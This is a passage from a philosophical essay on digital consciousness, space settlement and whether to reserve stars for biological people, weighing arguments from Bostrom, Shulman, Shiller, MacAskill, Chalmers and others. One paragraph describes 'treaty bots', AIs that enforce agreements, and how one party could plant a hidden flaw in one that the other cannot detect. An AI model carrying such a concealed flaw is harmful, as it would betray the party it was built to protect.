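The last condition is the most worrying for biological settlers. With k = 100 and a biological share of 0.01%, digital minds would outnumber biological people by about a million to one, if each digital life is worth about as much as a human one. With k = 10^15, the ratio would be 10^19 to one. As Shulman and Bostrom note, democratic principles would entitle such a supermajority to political control, including control over property rights, so it could legally vote to abolish the reserve.

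Digital societies might also change very fast. Bostrom and Shulman note that if wars, revolutions and expropriations happened as often as they have in the past, but on digital timescales, anyone could expect to face an implausible number of upheavals within a normal human lifespan. If digital societies ran a thousand times faster than ours, an eighty-year human life would span eighty thousand years of their politics. Forethought also warns of threats, in which one group commits to doing something another finds terrible unless it gets its way. Anyone who cared about biological settlers would be easy to extort while those settlers were within reach.

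Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that live well, want to uphold the arrangement, and would design their successors to want the same. A second remedy is what Bostrom and Shulman call treaty bots, AIs that two parties build to permanently enforce an agreement, such as one that protects a minority. The parties might build the bot together so that each understands how it works, but this fails if one of them cannot detect a hidden flaw that the other put in. Or the less sophisticated party could design the bot and the more sophisticated party could inspect it, which fails if the less sophisticated party cannot build a good enough bot. Biological settlers would probably be the less sophisticated party, so both methods might fail for them.

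For many purposes a treaty bot would need to be at least as intelligent as a human, and so would be a digital mind whose consciousness is in doubt. It could protect the settlers just as well without being conscious. A harder problem is that digital minds, conscious or not, would probably see no point in insuring against the possibility that they lack consciousness. Doubt about digital consciousness is therefore unlikely to persuade a digital majority to keep the reserve, and its survival would have to depend on promises, respect for minorities or a motive that engineers had built in.

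Building in such a motive raises an ethical objection if the digital minds do feel. Many people would be uneasy about parents who engineered an embryo so that their child could never disagree with them, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether engineering a new mind to consent to human privileges is any better. They see two differences. Programmers have to give a machine some preferences, so there may be no natural default to leave alone. An engineered child might also have deeper desires that conflict with the implanted one, whereas engineers might be able to give a digital mind a mild preference for respecting humans that causes it no inner conflict. Shulman and Bostrom do not claim to have settled the matter. In the *Propositions*, they warn that engineered informed consent is an unreliable safeguard, and that we should try not to create minds that are likely to be miserable even if those minds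 would approve of their creation.

The other objection is that the reserve is unjust. If digital minds have the same moral status as humans and can do more good with the same stars, a permanent human privilege may look like a doctrine of racial supremacy, a comparison Shulman and Bostrom take seriously. They reply that people already find it acceptable to support minorities that are expensive to maintain, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. They also defend limits on digital reproduction. If humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would surely restrict the practice, so similar limits on digital minds need not be discriminatory. Such limits would help protect the biological share, since each new digital generation would otherwise have a claim on it.

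### Settlers who upload themselves

A reserve could also end even if nobody attacked it, because its members might choose to upload. Bostrom and Shulman would not regard this as a loss. They hold that uploading can be a way of surviving, much like waking from a coma, and the minimum they propose, a fantastically good life, includes the option of becoming "posthuman". The owners of a human share on their terms might therefore all freely choose to become digital. If uploads feel nothing, the share would then contain no conscious beings, which is the outcome the reserve was meant to prevent.

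If 1% of each generation uploaded and nobody replaced them, the biological population would halve in about seventy generations, and less than 2% of it would remain after four hundred generations, or ten thousand years. But real populations have children, and families that refused to upload would make up a growing share of each generation, so the reserve could recover if it still had room for them.

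Much then depends on who keeps the land and energy of settlers who upload. If uploaders can keep these resources and use them for computers, the space for biological people shrinks permanently. If the resources belong to the settlement, and anyone who uploads has to move to digital territory, the next biological generation inherits them. It also matters whether uploading destroys the brain, because a settler who could send a digital copy of herself to another galaxy and carry on with her own biological life would not reduce the reserve.

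*Stratified Utopia* calls for firewalls that stop information passing from the outer shells to the inner ones. Firewalls would weaken the temptation to upload, but only by keeping settlers ignorant of a life that might be better for them. They would also keep out any discovery about whether uploads have experiences, which the settlers would need to judge whether the reserve still had a purpose.

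## The case for putting biology first until consciousness is understood

Reserving 0.01% of the stars for biological settlers would leave the other 99.99% to digital minds that may feel nothing. Anyone who dreads that outcome could object to settling nearly everything before finding out whether those minds are conscious. On the most cautious view, large-scale digital settlement should wait until people understand which minds have experiences. In the meantime, biological people might settle some of the stars, or everyone might stay near home.

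Much of the support for this view comes from Derek Shiller's essay *The importance of getting digital consciousness right*, which describes the galaxy of cheerful zombies that biological settlers would insure against. Shiller does not propose sending such settlers. He thinks carrying biological bodies to other planets would be an unnecessary engineering burden, and he expects any widely dispersed descendants of humanity to be digital. The essay is about how a society on Earth could commit itself to the wrong kind of mind without noticing.

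### How zombies could win acceptance

In June 2022, Shiller thought chatbots might pass the Turing test within a decade, and that systems that seem to have beliefs and a personality would soon follow. Many people are lonely, and companies could sell them subscription friends or artificial pets. He thinks consciousness researchers are unlikely to agree on a theory within thirty years, so these machines would arrive before there is an accepted theory of consciousness.

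The public would then have to judge for itself. Few pet owners have a theory of consciousness. They think their dog is conscious because it acts as they would expect a conscious creature to act, and they would probably judge an artificial companion the same way. The companion's own words would make them more likely to think it conscious. When Shiller asked GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, whether it felt like something to be GPT-3, the reply was yes. Experts who disagree among themselves have little authority to contradict such claims. People also follow experts less readily on questions in which they have a personal stake, as someone who has had an artificial friend for ten years would.

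Companies and legislators would respond to what the public believed. If buyers want a conscious companion, the seller has a reason to make it insist that it has feelings as firmly as a person would, whether or not it has any. The cheapest way to build a convincing machine may not produce a conscious one. Shiller thinks the easiest approach may lead to zombies unless somebody understands experience and deliberately aims for it.

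If a good theory later implies that these machines feel nothing, people who act on it would have to accept that their machine friends and relatives do not matter morally, and perhaps take votes away from machines that already had them. Shiller also expects that no single discovery will settle the question, so people will have to weigh many considerations. Those people would have the most to lose from concluding that the machines feel nothing.

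The first of these steps is easy to defend, since people already use chatbots as companions. The step from convincing behaviour to zombies is the weakest, because Shiller allows that the easiest ways of building machines that seem conscious might also make them conscious. His only reply is that it would be irresponsible to assume so. This step also applies much better to engineered minds than to faithful uploads, since a company that copies a brain neuron by neuron is not taking the easiest route to convincing behaviour.

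Applying the argument to the stars also requires assuming that settlers would take their home society's standards with them. A mistake that might take a century to correct on one planet could then spread to thousands, with years of signal delay between them.

### Which mistake would be worse

In the comments on the essay, Aaron Bergman argued that the opposite error is more worrying. Mistaking zombies for conscious beings would be tragic, he wrote, but far less tragic than causing astronomical suffering in digital minds that nobody recognises because they do not behave like humans or animals. Shiller agreed that this was a serious worry but thought it much less likely. He argued that suffering evolved for a special role in animals with particular limitations, so engineers are unlikely to produce it by accident. Detailed simulations of biological brains might suffer, but he doubts that anyone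 will run many of them. He expects most plausible near-term digital minds to come from people who intend to make them conscious, so he thinks the likelier mistake is wrongly believing that they have succeeded. He was wary of ranking the two errors while the subject is so speculative.

The comparison depends on probabilities, which neither of them gave. If unnoticed suffering across a galaxy is a hundred times as bad as a galaxy of zombies, it deserves more attention unless it is more than a hundred times less likely. Shiller's confidence also seems more justified for companions than for settlers. He told another commenter that a society would need rather few digital minds for its cognitive work. That may be true on Earth, but it is harder to believe of a civilisation that runs industry around millions of stars.

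A decision about settlement can be made without resolving this disagreement. A pause on the mass production of digital minds postpones both errors.

### Why the first settlement may be final

Waiting makes sense only if the mistake would be hard to undo. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) gives reasons to think it would be. He expects the first period of space settlement to capture essentially all the resources humanity will ever have. The first wave of the fastest self-copying spacecraft could keep what it reached, because star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack.

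MacAskill thinks it is more likely than not that defenders of a star system would have the advantage over attackers, though he is not confident. An attacker would have to move its forces across light years in full view of the defender. Its information about the target would be years old, so the defender could keep moving whatever mattered. A dust cloud around the star would also protect the defender, because hitting a speck of dust at nearly the speed of light causes a powerful explosion. Owners might later trade or give away some stars, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one, whether that came from a race, an auction or some principled scheme.

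MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast craft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. He thinks this could become possible surprisingly soon after AI starts rapidly improving itself.

He also points out that fixed ownership does not settle everything, since ideas can spread between star systems even if nobody can conquer them. Digital settlers might therefore learn that they feel nothing and make way for minds that do. But a zombie that behaved exactly like a person would presumably deny that it felt nothing, as a person would. Biological settlers who learned that computers can feel could adjust more easily, by uploading themselves or building digital minds to live alongside them. This difference, an inference from MacAskill's account, is a good reason to send living people first if anyone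 goes before we know whether digital minds can be conscious.

The biological settlers might still refuse to share, which could greatly reduce the plan's value. Suppose they permanently keep a share s of the stars, and the civilisation later learns for certain whether digital minds feel. With value linear in resources, q = 0.8 and k = 100, the plan has an expected value of 80.2 − 79.2s, while sending only digital minds at once has an expected value of 80. The plan is better only if the first settlers keep less than about a quarter of one per cent of the stars. That is about 250 million stars in the Milky Way, so the limit would hardly restrict them for a very long time.

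### One failed factor

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use a simple model to show how a single flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future. They treat the value of a future as the product of several largely independent factors, each scored between 0 and 1. If the scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, the average is 0.78 but the product is only 0.021. With five factors drawn at random, the expected value is about 0.03, and a future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034.

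Treating experience as one of the factors is an inference, though a natural one for someone who thinks only conscious lives matter. A galaxy of minds without consciousness scores 0 on experience, so multiplying the factors gives it a value of 0, however peaceful, free and varied it looks. A small reserve of biological people would add some value, but on a linear view nearly all the potential value would still be lost.

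Biological settlers score badly on the other factor, size. If digital minds can feel and k is 100, a galaxy full of living people has a perfect score for experience but supports only 1% of the life it could. The model therefore gives little support to permanent biological settlement. The result supports waiting instead, because a civilisation that knew which efficient minds feel could score well on both factors. Scoring zombies at zero also assumes that friendship and achievement are worth nothing without consciousness.

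### What a wait is worth

In the running example, a civilisation that commits now should send only digital minds, for an expected value of 80. If it first learns whether digital minds feel, it will send them if they do (probability q = 0.8, value k = 100) and living people if they do not (value 1). Certain knowledge therefore raises the expected value by 0.25%, from 80 to 80.2. In general, the proportional gain is (1 − q)/(qk).

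Suppose, for illustration, that each year of delay forfeits one billionth of the reachable resources. The civilisation could then wait about 2.5 million years before the loss from delay exceeded the value of the knowledge. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Toby Ord (2021) calculates that the volume we can affect shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, because the expansion of space carries galaxies beyond the reach of anything we could send. At that rate, the civilisation could wait 12.5 million years.

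The table gives the longest worthwhile wait for three values of k, with q = 0.8. The middle value, a ratio of a billion, comes from Newberry's calculations, and the largest comes from Bostrom's capacity figures.

| Digital advantage k | Gain from certain knowledge | Longest wait if each year costs one billionth | Longest wait at Ord's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25% | 2.5 million years | 12.5 million years |
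| 10^9 | 2.5 × 10^-10 | 3 months | 15 months |
| 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^-16 | 8 seconds | 40 seconds |

The waits become so short because the fallback is always a galaxy of living people, which looks less valuable as k grows. At k = 10^15, being able to choose that fallback correctly is worth almost nothing.

Ord's loss rate is three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second, but about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, and he thinks the relative loss matters more for most purposes. He had already used the same rate in *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) to argue against a "grand strategy of haste". His figures assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. Someone who cares only about the Milky Way would lose none of it this way, because gravity holds our galaxy and its nearest neighbours together, though its stars would keep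 burning their fuel.

Knowledge could be worth far more than the table suggests. A theory good enough to show that ordinary computers aren't conscious might also show how to build artificial minds that are. If those minds were as efficient as the digital ones, the civilisation could expect 100 instead of 80 in the running example, a gain of 25% for every value of k. It could then wait until a fifth of the reachable universe was lost, about a billion years by Ord's estimates, and still break even. Even if the new minds were a thousand times less efficient than digital ones, at k = 10^15 the knowledge would justify a wait of more than a million years. For anyone with linear values and a high k, the case for waiting therefore rests almost entirely on the hope of discovering how to build conscious artificial minds.

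Partial knowledge could be worth much less than a full understanding of consciousness. If research could never push a person's credence in digital consciousness below the break-even level, she would gain nothing by waiting for it. If value is linear, research is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision, either by making digital experience seem extremely unlikely or by providing a better alternative.

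The recession of galaxies may also be the smallest loss from waiting. A civilisation confined to one planet might destroy itself before it leaves. At an assumed risk of one in 10,000 a year, 25 years of waiting would cancel the whole 0.25% gain. Ord expects a civilisation with many independent settlements to be much more robust to disasters. A few biological colonies could provide that protection while leaving most of the stars unclaimed, which supports sending people during the wait more than it supports keeping everyone at home.

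### If agreement never comes

Shiller sees little progress towards consensus on consciousness since 1990. He says rival schools start from different assumptions and develop their own theories, and academic careers reward people for sticking to one. A rule that digital settlers must wait for agreement could therefore become an unintended permanent ban.

Another commenter, Stefan Schubert, asked how experts could present a united view if they were going to keep disagreeing. Shiller replied that they might agree on conditional estimates, for example that a future system has no chance of being conscious on one set of assumptions, a 2 to 20% chance on a second and a 30 to 80% chance on a third. Schubert doubted that the public would see this as a consensus, and Shiller conceded that he was probably right.

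Such a verdict would also do little to inform the decision about settlers. If the three sets of assumptions are equally likely, Shiller's invented figures give an overall credence between 11% and 33%. That is low enough to worry most people but still far above the break-even credence at k = 100. The verdict would matter more to someone who wants high assurance that the settlers feel, though it would not give her that assurance.

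A better reply is to set a time limit on the wait. MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years, and he singles out the use of space resources as something nobody is yet wise enough to decide permanently. Each generation would then have to ask whether consciousness research was still making progress. He admits that rival groups might spend enormous resources competing for influence as each deadline approached. Still, Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them, and filling a galaxy with minds convinced of their own consciousness looks like such a choice. They accept substrate independence, so their advice does not depend on sharing Shiller's fear of zombies.

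If research has only a one in ten chance of ever giving the answer, the longest worthwhile wait is about a tenth as long. At k = 100 and Ord's rate, that is still more than a million years, assuming the only loss from waiting is the galaxies that recede out of reach.

### Rivals who do not wait

A country or company that ignored the pause might be able to keep whatever it took. Bostrom and Shulman think a race to outgrow everyone else may be more likely than an immediate attack, and they want further agreements to supplement the Outer Space Treaty and reduce conflict over space resources. MacAskill suggests a clause that would allow travel beyond the Solar System only with international agreement, or only for science. Governments hardly discuss such rules, presumably because they think rapid expansion is extremely unlikely within the next few decades. MacAskill suspects that for now the clause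 could pass without much resistance.

MacAskill answers a similar worry about cheating on a slowdown in AI development by noting that the two sides interact repeatedly, so each can detect the other's cheating and respond, which makes cooperation easier. This answer is weaker for starships because nobody can recall a fast ship once it has left, so enforcement would have to come before launch. Rivals would notice the vast solar collectors needed to send a fleet to the whole galaxy, but they might miss a few self-copying craft bound for the nearest stars.

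The harm a cheat would do depends on how the cheat would use the stars. If a rival sent digital minds much like the ones an impartial person would have sent, the galaxy would still have an expected value of 80, and she would lose only the extra 0.2 she hoped to gain by waiting. The serious danger is a rival who would waste the stars or fill them with misery. In the running example, waiting is a mistake if it adds more than about a one in 400 chance that such a rival takes everything and makes it worthless.

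### People who cannot wait

On a total view, a long delay matters only because it forfeits resources and brings risks. People alive now have more to lose from it. Bostrom and Shulman think that advanced AI could give humans perfect health and extreme longevity, and they regard uploading as a way to survive. If uploading had to wait for a theory of consciousness, a woman who is eighty now would probably die before she could use it.

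A pause on interstellar settlement alone would do little harm to a dying person who hopes to be uploaded, since medicine and industry could continue within the Solar System. But Shiller's argument is about what happens on Earth. A pause strict enough to stop zombies from becoming established would have to restrict uploading there, or at least delay legal rights for uploads. If uploads do feel, such a rule could let that person die needlessly. An exemption for dying people would be humane, but it would also create a population of uploaded parents and grandparents whose families would be especially unlikely to accept a theory that uploads feel nothing.

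## Whether digital minds would have experiences, and whether value depends on it

The running example sets q, the credence that digital minds have experiences, at 0.8, but nothing so far has justified that figure. People who put q that high usually believe in substrate independence, most of them because they are functionalists. Functionalists think a state counts as pain because of its causes and effects. Injury brings it on, and it makes the sufferer wince, complain and avoid the cause. On this view, a computer with such a state would be in pain. Sceptics reply that a state could have all these causes and effects without hurting.

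### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known attempt to get past this disagreement is Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) Chalmers defends a principle he calls organizational invariance, which holds that two systems have exactly the same experiences if they share the same functional organization and are in corresponding states. A system's functional organization consists of its components, the states each can be in, and how each one's next state depends on the others and on signals from outside, regardless of what the components are made of. The two systems must share this organization in enough detail to determine everything they would do or say. For a brain, Chalmers thinks a description at the level of neurons is probably detailed enough.

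Chalmers wanted an argument because intuitions about odd cases had led to a stalemate. Block had imagined the population of China organized like the neurons in a brain, and found it bizarre to think that a group mind would result. The philosopher John Searle thought the same about systems built from water pipes or wind machines. Chalmers answers that 100 billion neurons do produce experience, even though that is just as surprising.

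Suppose that a silicon duplicate of a man's brain, called Robot, would feel nothing. Surgeons replace one of the man's neurons with a chip that turns the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones. Then they replace the neuron next to it, and the two chips can now exchange digital signals directly. They continue until no neurons remain and he has become a copy of Robot. Every chip does what its neuron did, so he behaves the same way at every stage. If he starts with rich experience and ends with none, it must disappear along the way, either suddenly or gradually.

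If consciousness disappeared all at once as neurons were replaced, a single replacement would have to switch off a whole field of experience. Surgeons could then turn a person's inner life on and off by swapping one neuron, or perhaps a few molecules inside it. Chalmers knows of no fundamental law of nature that produces such a sudden change.

If experience fades instead, somebody about halfway along has only dim experiences. Chalmers calls him Joe and imagines him at a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he sees tepid pink and murky brown. He complains about a throbbing headache but feels only a twinge. He reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing and has no way to find out. Chalmers thinks it is very hard to believe that a rational, conscious being could be so mistaken. He therefore rejects the assumption that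 led to Joe and concludes that Robot would have experiences.

People do lose experience gradually as they fall asleep, but their behaviour changes too, and a drowsy person does not insist that she is wide awake. Some blind patients deny that they are blind, but their capacity to form beliefs, unlike Joe's, is damaged. Chalmers offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. Someone can still accept that Joe is possible, or that experience could black out suddenly, if she is willing to accept the implausible consequences.

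In a passage that Chalmers quotes, Searle imagines a patient whose experience shrinks as chips replace his neurons. Doctors hold up a red object, and the patient wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. He is not mistaken about his experience, but he has lost control of what he says. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could contain this new horror, because the remaining neurons do exactly what they would have done without the operation, and Searle surely would not attribute the horror to the chips.

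Digital settlers, however, would be software, not brains with chips in place of neurons. Chalmers reaches that case by extending the series. He replaces each neuron with a tiny clerk who passes on the right signals, then has fewer and fewer clerks do the work, with written records of each component's state, until only one is left. The original pattern of causes still holds among the marks on the clerk's paper, so by the same reasoning the system has experiences, although the clerk does not share them. A processor that updates a billion simulated neurons in turn is in much the same position as the last clerk. The conclusion is easier to accept for the chips than for the clerk, and someone who accepts it only for the chips will think that a silicon brain could have experiences but an upload on an ordinary computer could not.

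A companion argument concerns what an upload's experiences would be like. Suppose Robot sees blue where Chalmers sees red. Then somewhere in the series, two stages that differ in at most a tenth of the brain must see noticeably different colours. Surgeons could install the chips for that tenth as a backup circuit with a switch. Each flip would change how an apple looks to the patient, from red to blue or back, but the patient would notice nothing even while paying full attention. If that is absurd, a faithful upload would enjoy a sunset just as much as the person it copied, and the worry that digital experience might be thinner than ours would apply only to digital minds of other designs. Chalmers has since come to regard the argument about Joe as the stronger of the two, as Mogensen points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025).

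### How a sceptic can resist

Mogensen thinks the argument about Joe is perhaps the strongest for substrate independence, but he shows how someone who believes consciousness requires biology can resist it. Doing so requires two assumptions that he describes as plausible but controversial. The first is that the boundary of consciousness is vague, like that of baldness. The second is that an experience corresponds to a single pattern of activity spread across much of the brain, so chips could not remove it piece by piece.

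If the vivid experience of the game is a certain pattern of brain activity, as water is H2O, then replacing Joe's neurons with chips keeps the pattern and changes only its material. He never acquires a different pattern that could be a dimmer experience. But it becomes unclear whether the thing in his skull still counts as a brain. In the middle of the series, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that he has the original vivid experience, but he definitely has no other. So he never sees pink while swearing that it is red, and there is no single neuron whose replacement definitely ends his experience.

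This escape has a drawback, because some people in the series would be neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious, and it is hard to imagine what that would mean. It also shows only that a biological theory can survive the argument, not that the theory is true. But this still matters for q, because if the best argument for substrate independence does not rule out its main rival, a person has less reason to be nearly certain that uploads feel.

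Mogensen reports a more direct reply from Block. Chalmers claims that nothing is wrong with Joe, since his functional organization is intact. Block objects that this begs the question. On a natural reading, the processes by which Joe is supposed to notice his own experiences are misfiring badly, which is a malfunction whatever his organization. Mogensen sympathizes with the objection but would not be surprised if someone repaired the argument, since something bizarre is obviously going on in Joe. A sceptic could also ask why anyone who discounts everything Robot says about its feelings should trust what Joe says, when the same chips produce a good part of it.

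Another reply is that the argument is sound but will never apply, because it covers only a device that does everything the neurons do. Mogensen cites the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao for the possibility that only neurons and the cells around them could match a brain's organization in full detail. Chalmers accepts that if silicon could not copy what a neuron does, his principle would not apply to silicon. Uploads would then be approximations, and the argument would guarantee nothing about them because it depends on exact copies at every step. It also guarantees nothing about engineered minds, since they do not copy anybody's organization.

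### Why computing might not be enough

Searle's best-known objection applies to computer programs in general. He imagined himself in a room, following rules for manipulating Chinese characters so well that people outside think he speaks Chinese, though he understands none of it. He also noted that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. The usual reply is that simulating some things does reproduce them, since a simulated adding machine really adds. Searle's comparison should therefore persuade only people who already think experience is more like rain than like addition.

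Carroll summarises Block's doubt as the view that consciousness involves more than the functional aspects of inputs and outputs. Chalmers agrees that inputs and outputs are not enough, since his principle also requires the same internal causal organization. They disagree about whether a neuron's internal mechanism matters if a chip could replace it and have the same effects on its neighbours.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth ties experience to life. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he considers it a serious mistake to infer that a machine is conscious because it is intelligent. His essay on "the mythology of conscious AI" won the 2025 Berggruen prize, and Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, praises it as a rigorous challenge to the idea that complex computation can give rise to consciousness. Seth thinks a brain's first task is to keep a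 body alive, and that feelings such as hunger and fear grow out of that task. Living cells also have to keep rebuilding themselves, so a brain's software cannot be separated from its hardware as a laptop's can.

The evidence for this view is hard to weigh because everything we know to be conscious is alive and also has a brain with a particular kind of organization. We have never been able to check for consciousness in something that has only one of the two. If consciousness requires life, an upload running on a computer would not be conscious, however exact the copy.

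Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory excludes ordinary computers for another reason. It identifies experience with how much the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Experience therefore depends on a system's physical wiring, not its program. Each transistor in a conventional computer responds to only a few others at a time, so the machine has almost no integration, whether it is running a spreadsheet or a perfect upload. On this theory, the last clerk in Chalmers's series has lost the experience that the chips might have kept. But the theory does not require living tissue. A machine with a separate physical part for each neuron, wired together as a brain is, might have a great deal of experience.

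Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, group it with electromagnetic field theories of consciousness, as theories that arguably allow conscious machines only with unconventional hardware. They find the motivations for such theories weak and think it would be unreasonable to be highly confident that one of them is correct, though they are not highly confident that all of them are false. They also call biological theories neither particularly popular nor well motivated. Their paper argues for taking the interests of machines seriously, so a reader may want to discount their verdict a little, though they do cite figures on popularity.

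### What the surveys found

Caviola and Saad (2025) describe the most relevant survey in *Futures with Digital Minds*. In February and March 2025 they questioned 67 people: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, seven professional forecasters, and four with no specific expertise. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience and asked how likely it was that such minds are possible in principle, then asked the same question about particular kinds of system.

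| Could it have experiences, in principle? | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Any computer system | 90% | 86.4% |
| Brain simulations | 88% | 81.3% |
| Other systems, such as brain-like or quantum hardware | 85% | 76.4% |
| Machine-learning systems | 70% | 64.7% |

These figures probably run high. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that study digital minds, and they warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider such minds likely or important. Some answers differed greatly by profession. Researchers on digital minds gave a median of 50.5% for the creation of a digital mind by 2040, while forecasters gave 15%, though only seven forecasters took part. The "in principle" wording also makes the figures too high as estimates of q, because it covers whether some system of a given kind could have experiences, while q concerns the particular minds that a civilisation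 sends. Someone starting from the survey might put q near 0.88 for uploads and 0.70 for engineered minds, then lower both. The running example's 0.8 lies between those starting points.

Other surveys report how many respondents hold a view, not how probable they think it is, so a philosopher who leans towards machine consciousness with 55% confidence counts the same as one who is certain. Bradley and Saad cite the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which 50% of the philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards consciousness in future AI systems and 22% rejected it or leaned against it. In a separate survey of consciousness scientists, 67% thought that machines such as robots could be conscious, and 12% thought not. The PhilPapers survey also asked whether replacing a brain with a digital emulation amounts to survival or death, and more respondents chose death. That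 question is about personal identity, but for insurance only experience matters, and an upload could be a new person who feels everything its original felt.

Bradley and Saad imagine a company in 2080 that scans the brains of thousands of volunteers and combines the results into one emulation, Emma. They suggest that even on present evidence, without the story's advances in consciousness science, it would be reasonable to give at least a 50% probability to Emma's being conscious and having moral interests. They add that it would be unreasonable to give less than 1% to her having interests at least comparable to an ordinary human's. Both figures are judgments rather than calculated results. The lower one equals the break-even credence when k is 100, so no one with linear values and a credence that Bradley and Saad would call reasonable has grounds to prefer living settlers to emulations with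 that advantage.

### Three ways of being wrong

A credence of 0.8 leaves a 20% chance of failure, and the failure could happen in quite different ways:

- No computer can feel, whatever program it runs.
- Emulations of brains can feel, but the cheaper minds that engineers design from scratch cannot.
- Some designs feel and others do not, and nobody can tell which.

The survey averages imply a 13.6% chance that no computer can feel. They put the chance that brain simulations can feel at 81.3%, and the chance that machine-learning systems can at 64.7%. Anyone who holds both of those estimates must give at least a 16.6% chance that simulated brains can feel and machine-learning systems cannot. The averages therefore suggest that less than two-fifths of the 35.3% doubt about machine-learning systems is doubt about computers as such. A different design might remove the rest.

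Varied digital designs can therefore provide some of the insurance that biological settlers are meant to provide. Suppose engineered minds have the usual advantage over living people, k = 100, and assume that emulations need five times as much computing, so their advantage is 20. A civilisation sends engineered minds to 99% of the stars and must choose what to send to the remaining 1%. The table gives the value of that last 1%, in units where a galaxy of biological people is worth 1.

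| | Emulations at 1% of the stars | Living people at 1% of the stars |
|---|---|---|
| All these digital minds feel | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Only emulations feel | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| No digital mind feels | 0 | 0.01 |

If the cheap designs fail and emulations do not, the emulations are worth 20 times as much as living people would be at the same stars. Living people are the better choice only in the bottom row, and even there the reason for the failure matters. If integrated information theory is right, or if Block's missing ingredient is a mechanism that other materials could share, machines with brain-like hardware might do as well as living people. Caviola and Saad report one respondent's view that such hardware is especially promising because it could more clearly replicate the brain's functions, whereas software arguably just simulates them. Biology is necessary only if Seth is right that experience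 requires life, or if nobody can work out which machines would have experiences.

When nobody can tell which designs of digital mind are conscious, sending many designs reduces the risk that none of them is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that computers can be conscious at all and that, if they can, each of ten equally efficient designs has an independent 30% chance of being conscious. A civilisation that picks one design has a 73% chance of filling the galaxy with minds that feel nothing. If it divides the stars equally among all ten, the chance that none is conscious falls to about 12.5%. More designs would bring it closer to 10% but not below, because there is a 10% chance that no computer can be conscious.

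This spread leaves the galaxy's expected value at 27, since each design has the same overall chance of being conscious. Even a person with linear values could therefore agree to it, whereas giving a share to biological settlers always lowers the expected value for her. The calculation overstates the benefit of spreading by treating the designs as independent. Ten chatbots from rival companies would probably either all be conscious or all not be. It would be better to choose designs that rival theories favour. One might broadcast information across the whole system to many specialised modules, which is roughly what global workspace theory takes consciousness to be. Another might copy a brain neuron by neuron, and a third might run on hardware that could support consciousness according to integrated information theory.

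The variety of designs would also have to last. If a design that feels nothing needs slightly fewer resources to run, its copies could gradually take over the stars held by designs that feel. Nobody would see a reason to stop them, because by hypothesis nobody can tell which designs feel.

Shiller expects the disagreement about consciousness to persist, and McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, thinks the question is intractable. He argues that people cannot even agree on how uncertain to be, since some confidently rule out consciousness in current chatbots and others do not. He proposes asking instead about valence, which is whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant. He gives the example of sharks, which lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so biologists can rule out colour experience in them without knowing whether they are conscious. Similarly,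 a researcher might find out whether a machine has states that would be pleasant or unpleasant if it were conscious.

McClelland wants to prevent suffering in machines, but the method could also be used for digital settlers. Engineers who do not know which of ten designs is conscious could still try to make sure that each one would enjoy its life if it were conscious. That would not change q, but it would make k more likely to be positive. Critics doubt that an unfelt state can be pleasant. McClelland replies that a growing body of experiments suggests that emotions people never consciously feel can still guide their behaviour. He adds that someone who rejects this evidence can still ask whether a state would be pleasant or unpleasant if it were felt.

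### Whether a life needs experience to go well

The arguments so far assume that a galaxy without experience is worthless. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some machines can have good or bad lives without experience, and that such machines may already exist. They have in mind language agents, which combine a language model with written records of the system's observations, desires and plans. In an experiment by Park and colleagues in 2023, such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, whose description gave it the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, visited every resident to invite them and ask which activities they would like, then used the answers in its plans.

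The argument combines theories of mind with theories of wellbeing. On one popular view, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On another, a system has a desire if treating it as a rational agent with that desire predicts its behaviour well. The party planner meets both standards, and it would be hard to explain its day without mentioning the party. A third group of views also requires a disposition to have certain experiences, and on some of these a machine without experience cannot have desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think most theories do not require this. They argue that someone could want to do her duty without taking pleasure in it, and that we could know visiting aliens had desires before we knew whether they had experiences.

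The second half of the argument is about what makes a life go well. If a life goes well when one's desires are satisfied, then a successful party makes the agent's life go better. If it goes well through goods such as knowledge and achievement, agents might have those too. The argument has to show that the agent can feel something like pleasure only if pleasure alone matters. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the possibility of machine wellbeing is strong enough to change how people should treat the machines they build, though they do not claim to have proved that any machine has it.

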